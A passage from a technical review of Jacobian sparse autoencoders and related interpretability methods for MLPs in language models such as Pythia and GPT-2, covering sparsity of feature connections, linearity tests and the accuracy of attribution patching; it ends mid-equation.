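Real models mostly use normalisations such as LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Each output therefore depends on every input, so the derivative at each position is a full matrix. Over GPT-2 small's context of 1,024 tokens, these matrices have about 600 million entries in total. Fillingham and colleagues judged this too demanding for a training loop and fine-tuned their toy model to use DynamicTanh, an elementwise replacement.

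That seems more drastic than necessary. The Jacobian formula never uses LayerNorm's derivative by itself, only its product with the active decoder columns. Leaving aside LayerNorm's learned scale, the derivative is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top}{d} - \frac{u u^\top}{d}\right),$$

where $u$ is the normalised vector, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, $d$ the vector's length and $\mathbf{1}$ a vector of ones. Multiplying a decoder column by this takes a sum and a dot product, so there is no need to build the full matrix.

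### From one token to many

Describing a pair of features in general requires combining the pair's slopes over many tokens, and the way they are combined can change which edges look important.

The mean keeps the sign, but opposite slopes cancel. If the two inputs in the worked example were equally common, the edge from input feature 2 to output feature 2 would have a mean of 0, the same as for a pair with no connection. The mean absolute value would be 1, which shows the connection but not its sign. Reporting both helps because the absolute value of the mean divided by the mean absolute value measures how consistent the sign is. This ratio is 1 for an edge that never changes sign and 0 for one whose slopes cancel completely.

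Neither average reflects how often the two features are active together, so a pair that co-occurs on two tokens with a slope of 0.4 outranks a pair that co-occurs on 100,000 tokens with a slope of 0.1. Averaging over all tokens, with zeros where either feature is inactive, corrects for this but gives rare, specific connections low scores. Counting co-activations measures frequency but ignores influence. A feature that is active on most tokens co-occurs with nearly every other feature, and Farnik and colleagues note that TopK SAEs sometimes learn such features.

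Farnik and colleagues collected these statistics for three Pythia models over 10,000 documents of English web text. For each pair of features, they computed the count, mean slope, mean absolute slope and standard deviations, then summarised each statistic across pairs.

| Across feature pairs | Pythia-70m, layer 3 | Pythia-160m, layer 7 | Pythia-410m, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-activation count, median | 3 | 2 | 6 |
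| Co-activation count, mean | 179 | 63 | 119 |
| Mean absolute slope, median | 0.0087 | 0.0045 | 0.00068 |
| Mean absolute slope, mean | 0.0133 | 0.0072 | 0.0019 |
| Standard deviation of slope, median | 0.0022 | 0.0011 | 0.00026 |
| Standard deviation of absolute slope, median | 0.0018 | 0.00087 | 0.00020 |

The typical pair was active together on only two to six tokens, but a small number of very common pairs raised the mean to between 63 and 179. For most pairs, then, any average uses only a few tokens. Adding text increases these counts slowly. Farnik and colleagues' sample of 10 million tokens for Pythia-410m yielded 10.24 billion slopes, but two dictionaries of about 65,000 features each have 4.3 billion possible pairs, so there were fewer than three slopes per pair on average.

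Most slopes are small, but a minority of pairs have much larger ones. This is most noticeable in Pythia-410m, where the mean slope is nearly three times the median. The slopes are small partly because these dictionaries are Jacobian SAEs, which are trained with a penalty that favours small slopes.

For a pair whose slope never changes sign, the slope and its absolute value have the same standard deviation. The last two rows of the table report these standard deviations, so they would be identical if no pair changed sign. They differ in all three models, so at least some edges in real MLPs change sign from token to token, though the table can't show how many. Within a typical pair, the slopes vary by only about a quarter to two fifths of their average size. That figure is uncertain because each pair has so few tokens, and those tokens may come from similar text.

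Farnik and colleagues also examined some of the 32 feature pairs with the highest mean absolute slope in Pythia-410m. Two of these pairs have similar slopes but can differ greatly in slope times activation. In one, both features are active just before the "'t" of words like "didn't". The slope is about 0.4 and the input feature reaches activations near 20, so it can account for a large part of the output feature's activation. The other pair responds to "there" and has a slope of about 0.33. In the phrase "there is a ton of old fishing line", the input feature never exceeds 0.53, so slope times activation is at most 0.18, a small fraction of the output feature's peak activation of 4.8. Activations also don't reliably indicate where the slopes are large. In a small sample from Pythia-70m, the correlations between slopes and activations were mostly around 0.1.

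One remedy is to average the contribution instead of the slope:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(s_{y,i} > 0)\; s_{x,j}\, J_{ij}\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(s_{y,i} > 0)$ restricts the average to tokens where the output feature is active. With transcoders, the fixed virtual weight replaces $J_{ij}$ and comes outside the average. The result is called expected residual attribution. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) treats it as a proxy for a connection's effect on the model's output.

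In Turner and colleagues' one-layer model, a weight's size alone is a poor guide to its importance. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Its estimated effect on the model's predictions is about a thousand times smaller than that of the token's most effective weights, because other parts of the model outweigh it. These are fixed weights, not Jacobian entries, but a large Jacobian entry can matter just as little if the feature it drives has little effect on later layers. Averaging contributions doesn't solve that problem, and positive and negative contributions can still cancel. Turner and colleagues also found that a single weight typically improves the predictions on some tokens and worsens them on others.

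Fillingham and colleagues take the root mean square of integrated gradients, which average the slope along a path from zero to the actual activations and multiply it by the activation. The root mean square avoids cancellation between positive and negative values and gives extra weight to occasional large ones. They computed scores from 576 sampled points, and a new sample gave nearly identical scores. But their model had only 216,000 parameters, and in larger dictionaries most feature pairs would rarely appear in a sample of that size.

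## Training autoencoders so that few features connect

To make a Jacobian SAE pair, Farnik and colleagues train the SAEs before and after an MLP together and penalise the slopes between them.

### The loss

One SAE reconstructs the MLP's input $x$, the other reconstructs its output $y$, and both train on a single loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|.$$

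The first two terms are the mean squared reconstruction errors. The third is $\lambda$ times the average absolute slope in the active block. With $\lambda = 0$, the loss trains two ordinary SAEs side by side. The loss needs no penalty on the activations because TopK already limits each SAE to $k$ nonzero activations per token.

The absolute value in the third term favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. Reducing a slope by 0.01 lowers the penalty by the same amount whether the slope is large or small. Training can therefore push a weak connection close to zero if reconstruction doesn't depend on it, and keep a strong connection if reconstruction does. A squared penalty would fall most when the largest slopes shrink, and would hardly affect the small ones.

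Training could lower this loss just by rescaling the output SAE's features, making the encoder vectors shorter and the decoder vectors longer. Farnik and colleagues prevent this by keeping every decoder vector at length 1.

The first version of the method passed the input SAE's reconstruction through the MLP and trained the output SAE to reconstruct the result. Every change to the input SAE therefore altered the output SAE's training data. Early in training, the input SAE's reconstructions were meaningless, so the output SAE had nothing to learn from, and the Jacobian term passed the instability back to the input SAE. In the final version, the MLP runs on the model's true activation and the output SAE learns to reconstruct the true output. Farnik and colleagues also consider this version more faithful to the model, since both SAEs now describe vectors that actually pass through it.

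They trained Jacobian SAEs on Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, using 300 million tokens and $k = 32$. The dictionaries for Pythia-410m had 64 times as many features as the stream has dimensions, or about 65,000 features. For the smaller models, the multiple was 32 or 64. They phased in the penalty over the first 5% of training.

### Results on the Pythia models

TopK sets most activations to exactly zero, but nothing in the method forces slopes between active features to be exactly zero. Farnik and colleagues therefore counted the slopes above various small thresholds. Across 10 million tokens on layer 15 of Pythia-410m, a much smaller share of the 1,024 slopes per token exceeded these thresholds with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary ones. They found the same pattern in the two smaller models.

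Training for a sparse Jacobian makes reconstruction worse, by an amount that depends on $\lambda$. Farnik and colleagues measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when an SAE's reconstruction replaced the true activation, relative to the rise when they set the activation to zero. At small values of $\lambda$, Jacobian SAEs did about as well as ordinary ones. When $\lambda$ was above 1, every quality measure got worse. A range of values in between made the Jacobian far sparser and raised the prediction loss only slightly. The best value was about 0.5 for layer 15 of Pythia-410m and about 1 for layer 3 of Pythia-70m. With the same settings at every layer, the middle layers generally did worse than the early and late ones, so $\lambda$ probably needs tuning for each layer.

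Nearly all the damage from a large $\lambda$ was to the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues don't establish why, but the formula for the Jacobian suggests a reason. It contains the output SAE's encoder, whose vectors can have any length, and the input SAE's decoder, whose vectors must have length 1. Shrinking the output encoder's vectors therefore lowers the penalty, but it also makes the output activations too small to reconstruct $y$ well. The input SAE can't lower the penalty this way because its decoder vectors have a fixed length.

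A sparse Jacobian is only informative if the reconstruction is good. If the output SAE stops representing part of the MLP's output, the connections that produced that part disappear from the Jacobian, even though the MLP still computes it.

The features remained about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs. To test this, one language model wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it most. A second model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts would activate the feature. The two kinds of SAE had very similar scores on the odd-numbered layers of Pythia-410m and on all layers of Pythia-70m. The test evaluates each feature separately, so it can't show whether the connections between features make sense.

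Farnik and colleagues looked at examples of strongly connected feature pairs. For the negative contractions pair, the slope barely varied across the twelve strongest examples, staying between 0.389 and 0.399 whether the word was "didn't", "isn't" or "couldn't". But both features respond to the same position in the text, so the connection mostly shows a concept reappearing on the other side of the MLP, and we learn little from it about how the MLP builds one concept out of others.

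The method is also meant to produce a short list of the input features that the MLP uses to compute each output feature. Testing this would require checking whether an output feature's strongest inputs together explain when it is active. Farnik and colleagues instead ranked individual pairs of input and output features. They say that interpreting these pairs is subtle and leave it to future work.

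### Sparser or merely smaller

Counting slopes above a threshold can be misleading because the penalty makes slopes smaller. If it shrank them all by the same factor, fewer would exceed the threshold even though the pattern of connections had not changed.

Farnik and colleagues address this with $L_p$ norms, which summarise the size of all the entries in a single number:

$$\|J\|_p = \Big( \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|^p \Big)^{1/p}.$$

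With $p = 1$, the $L_p$ norm is the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries, so many small entries can outweigh a few large ones. In a Jacobian with one entry of 1 and a hundred entries of 0.1, for example, the small entries contribute 10 of the total of 11. As $p$ rises, the largest entries count for more, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value, which is 1 in this example.

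| | Entries above 0.07 | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_4$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 101 | 11 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Every entry halved | 1 | 5.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Only the small entries cut, to 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

The threshold count is the same whether all the entries are halved or only the small ones are cut, but the norms differ. Halving every entry lowers all the norms equally, while cutting the small entries lowers $L_1$ and $L_2$ and leaves the higher norms almost unchanged. In Pythia-70m, the Jacobian SAEs mostly followed the second pattern, so although their slopes became slightly smaller overall, most of the change was a real increase in sparsity.

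As a second control, Farnik and colleagues tested whether the sparsity depends on what the model learned. They cite earlier work in which ordinary SAEs had roughly equal interpretability scores on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights, which suggests that such scores can reflect something other than learned computation. They trained both kinds of SAE on copies of the Pythia models with randomly re-initialised weights. For both kinds, the Jacobians were substantially sparser in the trained models, and adding the penalty increased sparsity much more there.

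This is the best evidence that the penalty finds structure in the model, but it relies on counting slopes above a threshold. Training would also lower that count if it only scaled down the MLP's output. Repeating the comparison with a measure that overall scale doesn't affect, such as the ratio of $L_1$ to $L_4$, could rule this out.

Even such a ratio depends partly on units. If we stretched the model's activations tenfold along one output feature's direction and retrained the SAEs, the slopes into that feature would be ten times larger. The ratio would change, although the computation would be essentially the same.

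### Whether the model or the autoencoders become sparse

The penalty changes only the SAEs, not the model's weights. One could therefore object that the method makes the autoencoders sparse but not the model, and that if the aim is a sparse model, it would make more sense to remove weights from the model itself.

Pruning the weights would give us a different model, and explaining it might not explain the original. A Jacobian SAE pair leaves the MLP as it is and looks for a simpler way to describe it. A linear layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how much the description can matter:

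$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the original coordinates, both outputs depend on both inputs. The layer multiplies the direction $(1, 1)$ by 3 and the direction $(1, -1)$ by 1. If we use these two directions as the features on each side, the layer stays the same, but only two of the four connections remain.

The objection still has some force, because every linear map has a description of this kind. The singular value decomposition, a standard result in linear algebra, gives perpendicular input and output directions that connect one to one, even for a matrix of random numbers. Finding a sparse description is therefore not enough, and the directions must also be useful for other reasons. In a Jacobian SAE, they must reconstruct the activations on every token from only 32 features at a time, which a decomposition of a single matrix would not generally do. The comparison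 with random weights is important for the same reason. It tests whether trained models allow sparser descriptions than models with random weights.

### Independent tests

Fillingham and colleagues tested Jacobian SAEs on their toy model, which has four layers and a stream of 64 dimensions. Their benchmark, SCALAR, removes the connections between two SAEs, starting with the weakest. At each step it measures how far the predictions have moved from the original model's. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so a lower score means fewer connections are enough to keep the predictions close to the original model's.

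They tried twelve nonzero values of $\lambda$ on each layer's MLP and kept the one with the best score. They computed a second score, which compares the predictions with those of the model running on the full SAE reconstructions. This mostly removes the effect of reconstruction errors, leaving the effect of cutting connections. The table gives both scores in thousands.

| MLP layer | Full score, ordinary SAEs | Full score, best Jacobian SAEs | Connections only, ordinary SAEs | Connections only, largest $\lambda$ |
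|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 55.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 156.9 | 141.6 | 102.7 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 134.7 | 153.6 | 38.6 | 56.3 |

On the full score, Jacobian SAEs did better in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last. Fillingham and colleagues report an overall improvement of 8.5%, but the layer scores in the table add up to an improvement of only about 1%, so it is safer to rely on the results for individual layers.

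The last two columns show that the penalty can work as intended. In layer 2, the largest $\lambda$ lowered the connections-only score by a factor of about eleven, but it also raised the full score to 403, more than twice that of ordinary SAEs, because the reconstructions were so poor. In layer 3, no value of $\lambda$ improved either score. Fillingham and colleagues suggest that they may not have tried the best value of $\lambda$, or that some layers are harder to describe with sparse connections.

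They also propose Staircase SAEs, which share features across layers instead of penalising slopes. The SAE at each layer can use all the features of the earlier layers plus new ones, so a concept that persists across layers can keep the same feature. In GPT-2 small, human judges had no clear preference between the features of Staircase and ordinary SAEs.

The evidence on connections is less clear. Across whole transformer blocks of the toy model, the Staircase score (lower is better) was 63% better relative to the number of possible connections, but 29% worse in absolute terms. Sharing features increases the number of possible connections, up to twentyfold in the last block. In that block, the absolute score more than doubled, and the relative score improved by 89% only because there were so many more possible connections. The absolute score seems the better guide, because someone reading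 a circuit has to deal with the connections that matter.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, give a theoretical argument for penalising slopes. They suppose that hidden variables $Z$ produce the observed data through an unknown function, $X = g(Z)$, and ask how much of $Z$ we can recover from the data. In general, many different sets of hidden variables fit the data equally well. Zheng and colleagues prove that a sparsity penalty on the Jacobian of $g$ removes part of this ambiguity. Given two groups of observed variables, the penalty keeps the hidden variables that affect both groups separate from those that affect only one. If the observed variables depend on sufficiently varied sets of hidden variables, the method can recover every hidden variable individually.

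The proof requires $g$ to be smooth and to lose no information, so there can't be more hidden variables than observed ones. But the dictionaries of Farnik and colleagues have 32 or 64 times as many features as the stream has dimensions. The theorem also concerns the map from hidden variables to data, whereas the Jacobian SAE penalty applies to the map from one set of features to another. The theorem makes the penalty more plausible but doesn't guarantee that Jacobian SAEs find the model's true features.

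Zheng and colleagues also ran Jacobian SAEs on GPT-2 small and counted dead features, which almost never activate. They compared the counts with those for TopK SAEs and BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the number of active features per batch instead of per token. The counts for the three methods ranged from 62 to 439 out of 12,288, and they conclude that Jacobian SAEs keep more of their features in use. That is encouraging, though even 439 dead features would be less than 4% of the dictionary. They also cite Farnik and colleagues' results as evidence that the penalty can improve interpretability, but the scores in those results were only similar to those of ordinary SAEs.

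### Where the method applies

Jacobian SAEs cover one MLP at a time, so they don't describe attention or paths through several layers. An advantage is that researchers don't have to choose a task. Many methods for finding circuits start from prompts that all test one behaviour, whereas Jacobian SAEs train on ordinary text and cover everything the MLP does on that text.

The published results are for small models with plain MLPs, the largest being Pythia-410m. Farnik and colleagues expect the extension to gated MLPs to be fairly easy. The derivative is fairly easy to extend, but that doesn't establish whether gated MLPs also have sparse connections. Fillingham and colleagues could not train Jacobian SAEs effectively across whole transformer blocks. Attention makes the Jacobian far larger, because features at one position can affect features at every later position.

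### The Local Interaction Basis

An earlier attempt to find sparse connections, *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), used the singular value decomposition directly. It assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so that a suitable rotation of the layer's activations could reveal every feature.

The method first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. It drops directions with almost no variation and rescales the rest to equal variance. It then computes the Jacobian from this layer to the features of the following layer on many inputs, stacks the results into one tall matrix, and takes its singular vectors as the new directions. It drops directions that have no effect on the next layer. The procedure starts at the last layer and works backwards, because each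 layer's features depend on those of the layer after it.

This worked well on a small image classifier that sorts pictures into ten types of animals and vehicles. With only 25 connections between each pair of layers, the classifier stayed within 0.1 percentage points of its original accuracy. The method also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several directions. When Bushnaq and colleagues set this direction to its average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they understood what the direction does.

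The method largely failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95% of the connections before the prediction loss rose by 0.1, but they could do the same with plain PCA directions. With 768 directions on each side of a layer, even the remaining 5% would be about 29,000 connections. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others they examined had no clear meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their assumption about the number of features was wrong for language models. Jacobian SAEs drop that assumption but still choose features by their slopes.

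### Learning which connections to keep

A Jacobian SAE makes most slopes small, but someone still has to choose a threshold below which to ignore them, and the ignored slopes can add up to a large effect. The pseudonymous researcher jacobcd52 avoids both problems in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* by making most connections exactly zero.

The method replaces every MLP in the model with a cross-layer transcoder and adds an SAE for each attention layer's output. It then multiplies each virtual weight between two features by a mask, which is either 0 or 1. If $V_{ud}$ holds the virtual weights from upstream dictionary $u$ to downstream dictionary $d$, and $M_{ud}$ holds the masks, the downstream activations are

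$$\tilde{s}_d = \phi\Big( \sum_{u} (M_{ud} \odot V_{ud})\, \tilde{s}_u \Big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and the formula leaves out the biases. For connections that pass through attention, the formula also includes the model's own attention weights, so the method doesn't explain where the heads look. Every feature can also read the initial token embeddings directly, without a mask.

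Gradient descent can't adjust a value that jumps between 0 and 1. Training therefore uses a number between 0 and 1 for each connection and rounds it when running the network, but computes gradients as if there were no rounding. The loss penalises the number of connections that remain. It also penalises differences between the sparse network's activations and those the same dictionaries produce from the model's true activations. Without that second term, the sparse network could reproduce the model's activations through a different mechanism.

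jacobcd52 tested this on Pythia-70m with 4,096 features per dictionary, 16 of them active per token, and 200 million training tokens. As expected, reconstruction improved when the features had more connections. But it was poor even with no connections removed, because each layer's errors fed into the next. Many features also died during training, although this happened with ordinary dictionaries too.

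In a version with a median of about 100 connections per feature, some connections looked sensible. For example, a feature for capitalised words after "of" got its strongest inputs from features for "of". But it had 169 inputs, and most seemed to respond to "of" in different contexts, when a single "of" feature would have been enough. The "plural nouns" circuit had the same problem. jacobcd52 doubts that these results give much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries would, and expects clear benefits only below about 20 connections per feature.

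Masking is a stronger constraint than a sparse Jacobian because a masked connection is absent on every token. In a Jacobian SAE, an output feature may depend on a few input features on one token and a different few on the next. Masks are easier to use, since one list of connections covers all texts. But that list describes the substitute network, while the slopes in a Jacobian SAE come from the model's own MLP.

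Masks also take a lot of memory, because every pair of features needs one. Two dictionaries of 4,096 features need about 17 million masks. jacobcd52 suggests considering only about 1,000 candidate connections per feature, chosen by how often the two features are active together. That would use much less memory, but it would tend to discard inhibitory connections, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time.

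## Testing whether the local slope describes the whole function

A slope describes the effect of a small change in an upstream feature. Removing the feature altogether is a much bigger change, and it can have a large effect even where the slope is close to zero. This matters most for Jacobian SAEs, because their training pushes most slopes towards zero, so connected features can look unconnected. Farnik and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse Jacobian doesn't guarantee sparse connections, although sparse connections do guarantee a sparse Jacobian. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so its slope also describes the effect of large changes. Farnik and colleagues therefore measured how close to linear the functions between features are.

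### Tracing the curve for one pair

The test looks at one token and one pair of features at a time:

1. Encode the MLP's input on that token to get the upstream activations.
2. Pick an active upstream feature $j$ and an active downstream feature $i$ at random.
3. Vary feature $j$ over its natural range, keeping every other upstream feature at its value on that token.
4. At each value, decode the upstream features, run the MLP, encode the output and record the activation of feature $i$.
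5. Classify the shape of the resulting curve.
6. Separately, lower feature $j$ from its original value by a set amount, and compare the change in feature $i$ with the slope's prediction.

Farnik and colleagues varied each feature's activation from 0 to 5, or to one unit above its original value if that was higher. The median activation was 2.5, and the range ended at 5 in 92% of cases. They left out negative values because SAE activations are never negative. In the last step, they subtracted 1 from every feature's activation, regardless of its value.

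Many of the curves that weren't linear resembled a JumpReLU, a function that is zero up to a threshold, where it jumps to the threshold value, and equal to its input above that. The category also includes stretched, flipped and shifted versions, and steps that are flat on both sides of the jump. The curve is straight on either side of the jump, so the slope is accurate for any change that doesn't cross the jump.

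Of 10,000 curves, 88% were linear, 10% were JumpReLU-shaped and 2% were neither. Farnik and colleagues don't name the model for this split, but they present it with plots from layer 3 of Pythia-70m. For the comparison with a set step, they used 10 million pairs from layer 15 of Pythia-410m. In 97.7% of these, the change in the downstream feature was almost exactly equal in size to the slope. Of 10,000 pairs from layer 3 of Pythia-70m, 97.5% had a slope and a change that agreed, 2.1% formed a cluster with a slope near zero and a large change, and 0.4% were outliers. Most of the irregular curves were in the 97.5%, because their slopes change slowly.

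They also estimated each curve's second derivative, using differences over intervals of 0.005. On average it was extremely small, and for the vast majority of curves it was effectively zero. They reported its mean, mean absolute value and maximum. The mean is the least informative of these because it depends only on how much the slope differs between the two ends of the range, so even a step has a mean second derivative of 0 if it is flat at both ends.

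The formula for the Jacobian suggests why the curves bend so little. With $P$ and $Q$ again standing for the effects of the input features on the neurons and of the neurons on the output features, differentiating once more gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}^2} = \sum_\ell Q_{i\ell}\, \phi''(z_\ell)\, P_{\ell j}^2,$$

as long as the output SAE keeps selecting the same features. The slope contains $P_{\ell j}$ once, but the second derivative contains its square. If each unit of feature $j$ moves a neuron's input by 0.1, that neuron's term in the slope has a factor of 0.1 and its term in the second derivative has a factor of 0.01. The second derivative of GELU is also never above 0.8, and it is close to zero for neurons far from the bend. A feature that acts weakly on many neurons will therefore have a nearly straight curve.

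Farnik and colleagues repeated the classification on samples of a million, at different layers of all three Pythia models and with different values of $\lambda$, $k$ and the dictionary size in the smaller ones. They report qualitatively the same results across models. They also found noticeably more linear curves with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary ones, and conclude that the penalty makes the function between the features more linear. Part of the difference may arise because the penalty makes many slopes smaller, and a nearly flat curve can easily be classified as linear.

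### When a flat slope hides a large effect

Suppose a downstream feature has an activation of 4 whenever the upstream feature's activation is above 2, and 0 otherwise. The downstream feature depends completely on the upstream one, but at an upstream activation of 2.5, the slope, which is the Jacobian entry, is 0. Subtracting 1 from the upstream activation takes it below the threshold, and the downstream activation falls from 4 to 0. Higher derivatives don't help, because they are also 0 at 2.5.

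Farnik and colleagues found this pattern in the cluster. The cluster's curves were typically JumpReLU-shaped, with the original activation so close to the jump that subtracting 1 moved it across.

In this setup, the jumps can only come from the TopK step in the output SAE. The decoder, the MLP and the linear part of the encoder are continuous, so a gradual change in the upstream feature changes every downstream pre-activation gradually. But TopK sets a feature to zero as soon as it falls out of the top 32, even if its pre-activation is still high.

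That allows a less dramatic reading of the cluster. Suppose a downstream feature is in 32nd place with a pre-activation of 4.00, the feature in 33rd place has 3.99, and the slope from the upstream feature to the one in 32nd place is 0.02. Subtracting 1 from the upstream feature lowers the 32nd-place feature's pre-activation to 3.98. If the other feature stays at 3.99, the two swap places, and the activation of the feature that was 32nd drops from 4 to 0. The slope correctly predicted the 0.02 change in pre-activation. The MLP's output has barely changed, and almost any other small disturbance could have caused the same swap.

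A large change in the cluster may reflect a strong dependence or a pre-activation close to the cutoff for the top 32. Recording the pre-activation along with the activation would separate these cases. If the pre-activation changes a lot, the upstream feature has a substantial effect, but if it hardly changes, the jump comes from the SAE's selection rule. Farnik and colleagues report only the activations, so it isn't clear how many of the 2.1% belong to each case.

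### Large effects and small ones

These percentages count every pair equally, however small its effect. In Pythia-410m, the median pair has a mean absolute slope of about 0.0007, so subtracting 1 from the upstream feature should change the downstream one by about 0.0007. If the true change were 0.002, the slope would be wrong by a factor of three, but the pair would still look like a match on a plot where some slopes reach 0.4. Farnik and colleagues don't give the tolerance they used for "linear" or for a match.

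By a rough calculation, the slope could be right for 97.5% of pairs and still miss most of the total change. On layer 3 of Pythia-70m, the mean absolute slope averages 0.0133 across pairs. Of every 1,000 pairs, 975 were on the line, and if their slopes were that size, their changes would add up to about 13. The 21 pairs in the cluster would exceed this total if their changes averaged more than 0.62. Farnik and colleagues call these changes "quite large" but don't give an average.

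The strongest pair they illustrate, from Pythia-410m, responds just before the "'t" of "didn't" and shows a different problem. In the top example, the slope is 0.399, the upstream feature peaks at 19.4 and the downstream one at 6.2. If the function were a straight line, removing the upstream feature would lower the downstream one by 7.7, to −1.5. But a downstream activation can't fall below zero, so the curve must bend or jump before the upstream activation reaches zero. In all twelve examples of this pair, the slope times the upstream activation exceeds the downstream activation by roughly an eighth to a quarter.

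Subtracting 1 from the upstream feature's activation wouldn't show whether the local slope describes the whole function. The slope is almost the same in examples where the feature peaks anywhere from 17 to 22, so the curve is probably straight in that region, and lowering the feature from 19.4 to 18.4 should change the output by about the predicted 0.4. That step is only 5% of the feature's activation, but it would push the weakly active "there" feature, which peaks at 0.53 in one example, below zero, a value the encoder never produces. Setting each feature to zero, or halving it, would be a fairer test across features.

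The test also covers only features that are already active, so it can detect a downstream feature switching off but not one switching on. With TopK, the two happen together, because the SAE always keeps 32 features. When one drops to zero, another rises from zero to replace it. The replacement is never in the sample, and its entry in the Jacobian is also zero.

### Moving one feature at a time

Even if every curve were straight, the downstream feature could still depend on combinations of upstream features. For example, the product $ab$ is linear in each factor when the other is fixed, so it would pass every step of the test on every token. Yet at $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the slopes are 2 and 3, so the Jacobian predicts that removing both features will lower the output by $3 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 12$, when the output is only 6.

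Tracing the same pair on several tokens could expose the problem, because the slope changes with $b$. But many other features would change too.

Plain MLPs can produce joint effects of this kind too. The mixed second derivative of output feature $i$ with respect to two input features $j$ and $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial^2 s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}\,\partial s_{x,k}} = \sum_\ell Q_{i\ell}\, \phi''(z_\ell)\, P_{\ell j} P_{\ell k}.$$

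The mixed second derivative for a pair of features has the same form as the second derivative for a single feature, so it might also be small. If all 32 active features change at once, the second-order part of the response includes 32 terms for single features and 496 for pairs. Even if each term is negligible alone, they may add up to something substantial, or they may largely cancel, and we can't determine which from curves for single features.

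### Larger models and gated MLPs

Two 2026 studies of larger models, most of which have gated MLPs, compare gradients with actual changes. Both measure effects on the model's final prediction rather than on a downstream feature, so they test the slope through many layers at once.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used residual-stream SAEs in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Across ten tasks, such as recalling capitals and simple addition, they added multiples of a feature's decoder vector to the residual stream and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. For very small steps, the gradient predicted this change almost perfectly, with a median ratio of actual to predicted effect between 1.000 and 1.001 in every model. However, these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than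 0.1%.

The next test used steps as large as each feature's highest observed activation. In one set of features, chosen by a statistical importance score, the gradient was off by more than half its value for 4% to 24% of features, depending on the model. With steps five times as large, that share rose to between 65% and 74%. For most of these features, the gradient is therefore a reasonable approximation within the range of observed activations but not far beyond it.

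The results within the natural range make the gradient look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Guo and colleagues compared it with a central difference, which combines a step up with an equal step down. For example, the function $x + x^2$ has a slope of 1 at $x = 0$, but a step up of 1 raises it by 2 and a step down of 1 leaves it unchanged. The slope is wrong for both steps, yet it exactly matches the central difference, $(2 - 0)/2 = 1$.

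Their removal test avoids this problem. They set one feature at a time to zero at every position except the first, and compared the effect with the gradient's prediction for the same prompt. When removal had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. The correlation between predicted and actual effects varied much more. It was 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.60 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.57 in Gemma-2-9B. Llama and Gemma both have gated MLPs, so gates alone can't explain the difference.

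Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, come closer to weighting errors by effect size. They studied attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate what would happen if one model component, such as an attention head, took the activation it has on an altered prompt. Their main measure averages the errors on the five components with the largest true effects, then divides by the range of true effects.

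| Task | Models with plain MLPs | Models with gated MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the right person in a sentence | GPT-2 18%, Pythia-410M 22% | Qwen2.5-1.5B 15%, Gemma-2-2B 17%, Llama-3.1-8B 20% |
| Choosing a greater number | Pythia-410M 36%, GPT-2 44% | Llama-3.1-8B 20% |
| Recalling a fact | Pythia-410M 69% | Qwen2.5-1.5B 42%, Gemma-2-2B 52%, Llama-3.1-8B 53%, Gemma-2-9B 61% |

The table omits a result of 7% for Gemma-2-2B on the number task, because that task needs two-digit numbers to be single tokens and Gemma's tokenizer splits them. The rows aren't directly comparable, since the first task swaps a name in the prompt and the other two insert a random token. Within each row, the gated models have a lower average error than the plain ones, although Llama-3.1-8B does slightly worse than GPT-2 on the first task. But the errors on the largest effects are much bigger than one might expect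 from Farnik and colleagues' 97.7%.

The extra layers probably account for much of this. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of individual neurons' activation functions with the curvature of the model's output with respect to the same neurons. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). When they used the neurons' own curvature to correct the gradient's estimates, the error rose above 750%. So even if a relationship is nearly straight across one MLP, it may not be straight across the rest of the model.

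Neither study traces curves between features on the two sides of a gated MLP, and there is a reason to expect more bending there. A gated neuron multiplies two quantities, and one upstream feature can change both. If $t$ is the change in that feature, and the neuron is in a region where its activation function is just the identity, its output is

$$(g + pt)(u + qt) = gu + (gq + up)\,t + pq\,t^2.$$

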